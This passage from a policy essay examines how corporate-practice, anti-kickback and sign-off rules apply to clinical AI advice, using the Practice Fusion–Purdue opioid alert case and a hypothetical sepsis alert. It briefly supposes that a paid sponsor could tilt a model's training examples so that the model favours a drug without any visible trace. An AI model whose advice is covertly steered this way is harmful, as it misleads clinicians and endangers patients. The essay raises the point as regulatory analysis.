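Samuels similarly proposes that states use the doctrine to limit AI systems that work without a clinician's direct supervision. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories*, California's attorney general has already warned that using AI to make treatment decisions, or to override a provider's view of what a patient needs, may violate the state's ban on corporate practice. Courts could disagree with the attorney general's reading of the law.

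The argument that a company cannot practise medicine because it cannot hold a licence fits autonomous AI better than it fitted employed doctors. For employed doctors, it relied on the doubtful claim that a company practises medicine when its licensed employees do. If an AI system diagnoses a patient and no licensed person takes part, the company running the system cannot say that a licensed employee made the diagnosis. But if a doctor reads the AI's advice and then decides, the claim is as doubtful as before, and a court has to ask whether the company controlled the doctor. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery considers it an open question how far health care companies may rely on AI under the corporate practice of medicine doctrine.

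### Objections to reviving the doctrine

The Mercatus Center's *Corporate Medicine* objects that the doctrine has spread from medical care to the business side of practices, where it discourages new business models that could lower costs. This objection is stronger for AI than for most products and services, because software can serve another patient at little extra cost.

Others doubt that a doctor's involvement is worth protecting at all. In August 2026, Emanuel and Khosla argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors using AI, at least for tasks that consist of thinking. Khosla is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, disagreed. He said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted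 that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. But what patients want could change if the results for AI alone were clearly better.

Another problem is that the doctrine concerns companies that own or manage a medical practice, and the company that sells the practice its software usually does neither. A doctor who owns a practice outright and answers to no manager can still get advice that somebody else paid to change. This happened to tens of thousands of American doctors between 2016 and 2019.

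### How an opioid maker paid for an alert

The company Practice Fusion gave doctors its electronic record system for free. It made some of its money from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts that appeared while a doctor was seeing a patient. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, describes how it sold one of these alerts to a maker of extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers that doctors should prescribe only in limited circumstances.

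The document calls the buyer "Pharma Co. X". That company was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which later admitted making the payments, according to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*.

When the two companies began talking in 2013, they considered a tool to screen patients for their risk of abusing opioids, but dropped it. Purdue was worried that doctors were becoming reluctant to prescribe high doses, and Practice Fusion marketed its software as a way to "influence provider behavior". One of Practice Fusion's managers estimated that an alert about pain would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. Practice Fusion knew it was illegal to sell alerts on the basis of expected sales. The manager told colleagues to leave the estimate out of the written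 proposal and "walk the client through" it instead.

Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay Practice Fusion $959,700. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage doctors to prescribe Purdue's products. Meanwhile, Purdue's marketing staff were suggesting edits to the alert, including adding extended-release opioids to the treatments it listed. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the change.

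The alert went live in July 2016 and worked in stages:

1. It encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. It then prompted the doctor to write a treatment plan and offered a menu. Opioids, including the extended-release kind, appeared on equal terms with options such as physical therapy and ordinary painkillers.

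Under federal guidelines published that March, doctors should prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain, and start with immediate-release opioids if they used opioids at all. People at both companies read the guidelines while designing the alert but did not follow them.

Nobody ordered doctors to choose an opioid from the menu or set a target for how often they should follow the alert. But doctors had no particular reason to distrust it, since the companies presented their alerts "as objective medical guidance", according to the Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty*.

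By spring 2019 the alert had appeared about 230 million times. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the alert depended on pain scores and presumably went more often to doctors whose patients were in pain. Citing a court filing, *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* (Prictor, 2022) puts the number of additional prescriptions in the tens of thousands.

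Even 100,000 extra prescriptions, enough to harm many patients, would be only one for every 2,300 alerts. A doctor who looked back over a year's decisions would probably have noticed nothing odd, and neither would an inspector who checked a sample of them.

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, made up of about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $118.6 million in civil settlements (Department of Justice, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*). The civil settlements also covered 13 other alerts that drug companies had allegedly paid for, and claims that Practice Fusion had obtained a government certificate for its software by deception. The company did not admit those allegations. Prosecutors deferred the criminal case on several conditions, including that an independent body approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion used it.

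### Why the kickback law worked

A ban on ownership or instructions would not have stopped this scheme, because Purdue did not own the doctors' practices or give the doctors orders. The scheme fell under the Anti-Kickback Statute of 1972, which, among other things, forbids anyone to take payment for "arranging for or recommending" goods or services that a federal health program may pay for. Like the rules that stop auditors from taking consulting work from the companies they audit, the statute removes a source of bias without requiring anyone to examine how the biased person reached a particular decision. Prosecutors did not have to show that any individual doctor had used poor judgment.

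The statute works well when someone outside the hospital pays to influence AI advice. But it doesn't cover a hospital that sets an alert's threshold to save on staff, or a developer whose model is simply wrong. It also requires proof that those involved acted knowingly and willfully, which is hard to get without insiders or internal emails. Prictor does not know how the Practice Fusion scheme came to light, but notes that at least two of four major American fraud cases against medical software companies began with whistleblowers, who can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers.

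An AI version of the scheme could be harder to prove. Anyone could read Practice Fusion's menu and see that opioids were on it. If a drug company paid to influence a model's training examples, the model might recommend the company's drug slightly more often, with no line of code or menu entry to show why.

### The older techniques against the three problems

Conflict rules are one of the five techniques professions use to protect judgment. The table gives a rough assessment of how each would work when an employer enforces AI advice, when professionals defer to it voluntarily, and when they lose the skill to judge it.

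| Technique | Enforcement | Deference | Loss of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership ban | Helps if the pressure comes from lay owners | No effect | No effect |
| Ban on instructions | Works well if it covers protocols and targets | No effect | No effect |
| Conflict rule | Removes some of the motives for it | Makes the advice more trustworthy, but not the professional more careful | No effect |
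| Personal sign-off | Gives the professional some leverage | Helps only if the signer must do part of the work | Helps for the same reason |
| Quota ban | Works well against adherence targets | Leaves more time to check | Little effect |

The older rules work best against enforcement, which they were more or less designed to prevent. Even there, an ownership ban is crude, because a doctor who owns a practice can discipline colleagues for ignoring an alert just as a lay owner can. Germany's ban on instructions would also not help if a medical director, rather than a lay manager, made the sepsis protocol compulsory.

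Most of the techniques do much less to limit deference, because they regulate who may give a professional orders, whereas deference depends on what the professional finds persuasive. The law does little to restrict an adviser who is merely convincing, and usually rightly so, since doctors ought to be persuaded by good advice. Haupt, in *Artificial Professional Advice*, observes that professional advice is valuable because the professional knows things that the client does not. A doctor using AI can be in a position a little like the client's, taking advice from a source whose reasoning they can't fully check. Clients have protections such as the adviser's duty of loyalty and the right to sue over careless advice. The rules on professional independence give the doctor no similar protection, because they are based on the assumption that the doctor is the expert.

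Personal sign-off is an exception. Under the engineers' rule of responsible charge, an engineer can't sign off on someone else's drawings just by reviewing them once they are finished. An equally strict rule for doctors would require them to examine the patient and form a view before approving the AI's recommendation. This would make deference harder and help doctors maintain their skills, but it would lose most of the time that AI saves. A looser rule that accepts review of finished work would save that time, but reviewers may then sign without checking the work.

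Disagreeing with an AI system also takes more effort than agreeing with it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan where an AI tool flags probable cancer. To reject the warning, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. *Healthcare AI 2025*, by the California lawyers Brown and Grimm (2025), advises doctors to record their reasoning when they choose not to rely on AI. It also recommends documenting the review of advice they accept, but a busy doctor may still find it easier to order the biopsy. None of the older techniques addresses this extra work, because it comes from the doctor's own caution and the design of the system.

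### The sepsis alert under the older rules

The imaginary hospital described earlier has a sepsis alert that produces 140 warnings per 1,000 stays. Twenty are correct, and the alert misses another 13 patients with sepsis. The hospital's managers have to decide who sets the threshold, what to do with the adherence figures and how to pay the vendor.

In most states the corporate practice doctrine would not stop a hospital's managers from setting the threshold, because hospitals are largely exempt from it. California's AB 1979 doesn't specify who must choose the settings either.

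The doctrine could matter more if the emergency doctors belong to a separate practice run by a management company. DLA Piper lists control of equipment selection among the powers that have worried California's attorney general. Vermont's new law bars private equity groups and hedge funds from controlling equipment selection or clinical standards. An alert threshold resembles both, since it is an equipment setting and a rule about which patients staff go to see.

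In a brief that does not bind the courts, the attorney general argues that a lay company may not even reserve the right to control a practice. If that is correct, a management contract that lets only the company change the threshold might give it unlawful reserved control, even if the company never changes the setting. This is an argument by analogy and not settled law. The company could reply that someone has to maintain the software, and that vendors often change settings for technical reasons.

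A reasonable division would be for the practice's doctors to approve changes that affect which patients the alert flags, and for the company to handle the rest. DLA Piper recommends recording clinical decisions through a governance committee of licensed professionals, which would suit this purpose. But the committee would offer little protection if the company could replace its members.

The hospital may generally track how often staff follow the alert, and it needs to do so to tell whether the alert is useful. But it has good reason not to set a target for how often they start treatment after a warning, because nobody knows the best rate in advance. A clinician who judged every warning correctly would start treatment after only 14% of them. Meeting a 95% target would mean treating at least 113 people per 1,000 stays who did not have sepsis. No clinician is always right, and it is often sensible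 to start antibiotics before the test results arrive, so the best rate is probably well above 14%. A target for examining flagged patients promptly doesn't require knowing that rate.

California's quota ban covers pharmacies, so it would not stop a hospital from setting a treatment target. In Germany, a target that lay managers imposed on doctors would probably be a forbidden instruction. AB 1979 might also prohibit such a target if the hospital punished staff for missing it, though no court has ruled on this yet.

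Paying the vendor for each admission is the riskiest choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the alert also runs in the emergency department, and the hospital pays the vendor $100 for every flagged patient it admits. The vendor lowers the threshold, so the alert flags 240 patients in every 1,000 instead of 140 and finds four more cases of sepsis. If the hospital admits half of the extra 100 patients, the vendor earns another $5,000. This arrangement looks a lot like payment for recommending a service that Medicare may cover. The kickback law has exceptions for some ordinary business payments, generally when the price doesn't depend on how much business results, so a flat annual fee would be much safer.

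### What would a regulator have to prove?

In a kickback case over the per-admission fee, the government would have to show that the vendor knowingly took the money in return for recommending admissions. The contract would prove the payment but not necessarily the intent, because the four extra sepsis cases are a defensible medical reason for lowering the threshold.

The Practice Fusion case was easier in this respect. Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* describes the government's argument that the alert's menu had departed from medical guidelines. A sepsis threshold may have no such guideline, since the best setting for Epic's model varied widely between health systems. A regulator would need records of who changed the setting, what they knew about its effects and what reason they gave at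 the time.

A case against the management company would depend more on documents than on motives. If the attorney general is right that a company can break the rule by holding a power it never uses, the regulator could rely on the contract and evidence that the threshold affects patients' care. Otherwise, it would also need an example of the company using that power. For AB 1979, the best evidence would be a policy or disciplinary record showing that staff could not safely disagree.

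If the contract has no improper terms, the vendor gets a flat fee, and staff accept wrong alerts only because they trust them, a regulator could prove very little under any of the older rules, even though patients could be just as badly off as in the other cases.

### What would a rule built for AI add?

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, contains some useful ideas, although the group wants fewer limits on AI care. The bill would license companies to treat patients with AI, give them a limited waiver of the corporate practice doctrine, and impose other duties on them instead. Companies whose AI acts on its own, with or without supervision, would owe patients a duty of loyalty. Licensed companies could not show advertising during a consultation, and would have to keep every version of their system for two years so that an inspector could replay a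 decision.

The bill would also let the state compare a company's recommendations with a regional average or another suitable benchmark. If the AI recommended the company's own affiliates significantly more often, the law would presume unlawful steering unless the company could show that patients benefited. This is a sensible answer to the problem of proof, because a tilt that shows up once in 2,300 alerts can be detected across millions of cases but not in a single one.

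However, the Cicero Institute's bill largely exempts software that only advises a clinician, as does the very similar *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group that drafts model laws for state legislators. Practice Fusion's pain alert would probably have needed no licence under the Cicero bill, so the duties that come with a licence would not have applied. A sepsis alert could need one if staff "reasonably relied upon" it as a substitute for their own judgment in an emergency, but even then the duty of loyalty would not cover a purely advisory system. The rule on keeping copies also excludes parts the company can't access, such as another firm's language model, which may be the part that produced the advice.

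A rule for AI advice should therefore start by covering advisory systems. It could require the hospital or practice to log every change that affects which patients an alert flags or what it recommends, along with the name of the clinician who approved the change. The system would also have to show on screen the name of anyone who paid to influence its advice. Disclosure would have given doctors a reason to be suspicious of Purdue's alert, though it would not have been enough to make the alert safe.

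To prevent deference, the rule would have to regulate the design of the system and the conditions in which people use it. For example, it could require that rejecting a recommendation take no more clicks than accepting it. It could also require hospitals to test, with realistic cases and normal time limits, whether their staff notice when the system is wrong. This would put the burden on the organization that chose the software. Prictor similarly argues that light regulation of advisory software leaves individual clinicians to identify bad recommendations themselves.

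Testing takes staff time, and small hospitals would find it hardest to pay for. They could share results for the same product, although results from a large teaching hospital might not apply well to a rural one with a single doctor on duty at night.

### What if staff ignore good advice?

Protecting the freedom to disagree could lead clinicians to reject more advice, including advice that would have saved a patient. The size of this risk depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose the imaginary hospital has 20,000 stays a year, so its alert produces about 400 correct warnings and 2,400 false ones. Suppose also that a new rule makes staff more confident about refusing, so the share of correct warnings after which they start treatment falls from 90% to 80%, and the share of false ones falls from 30% to 20%.

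Each year, 40 patients with sepsis would miss out on early treatment, and 240 patients without sepsis would avoid treatment they did not need. If early treatment cuts the risk of death from 15% to about 12%, the hospital would have roughly one more death from sepsis a year. That reduction in risk is close to the difference reported for the TREWS alert, which may exaggerate the benefit. Antibiotics or fluids would do little harm to most of the 240, but could put a few in serious danger, like Adam Hart's patient with the dialysis catheter. On these assumptions, it is hard to say whether patients would be better off.

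If a better alert produced only one false warning for every correct one, the same change in behaviour would still deprive 40 patients of early treatment but would spare only 40 others, instead of 240. A protection that makes sense for today's sepsis alerts could therefore do more harm than good with a much more accurate system.

As in the experiments described earlier, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Physicians Practice (2026), found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. Physicians Practice warns medical practices not to assume that more oversight by doctors is safer. But the review is a stronger argument against a rule that makes a doctor approve every output than against the much less restrictive rule that protects a nurse from punishment for refusing bad advice.

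A hospital could also reduce the number of patients who miss early care while preserving nurses' freedom to reject alerts. When a nurse rejects a high-scoring sepsis alert, a colleague could examine the patient within half an hour. Unlike the doctor's approval that UC Davis required, this second opinion would not bind the nurse. If it led to treatment for half of the 40 patients who would otherwise have missed early care, 20 more people a year would receive it.
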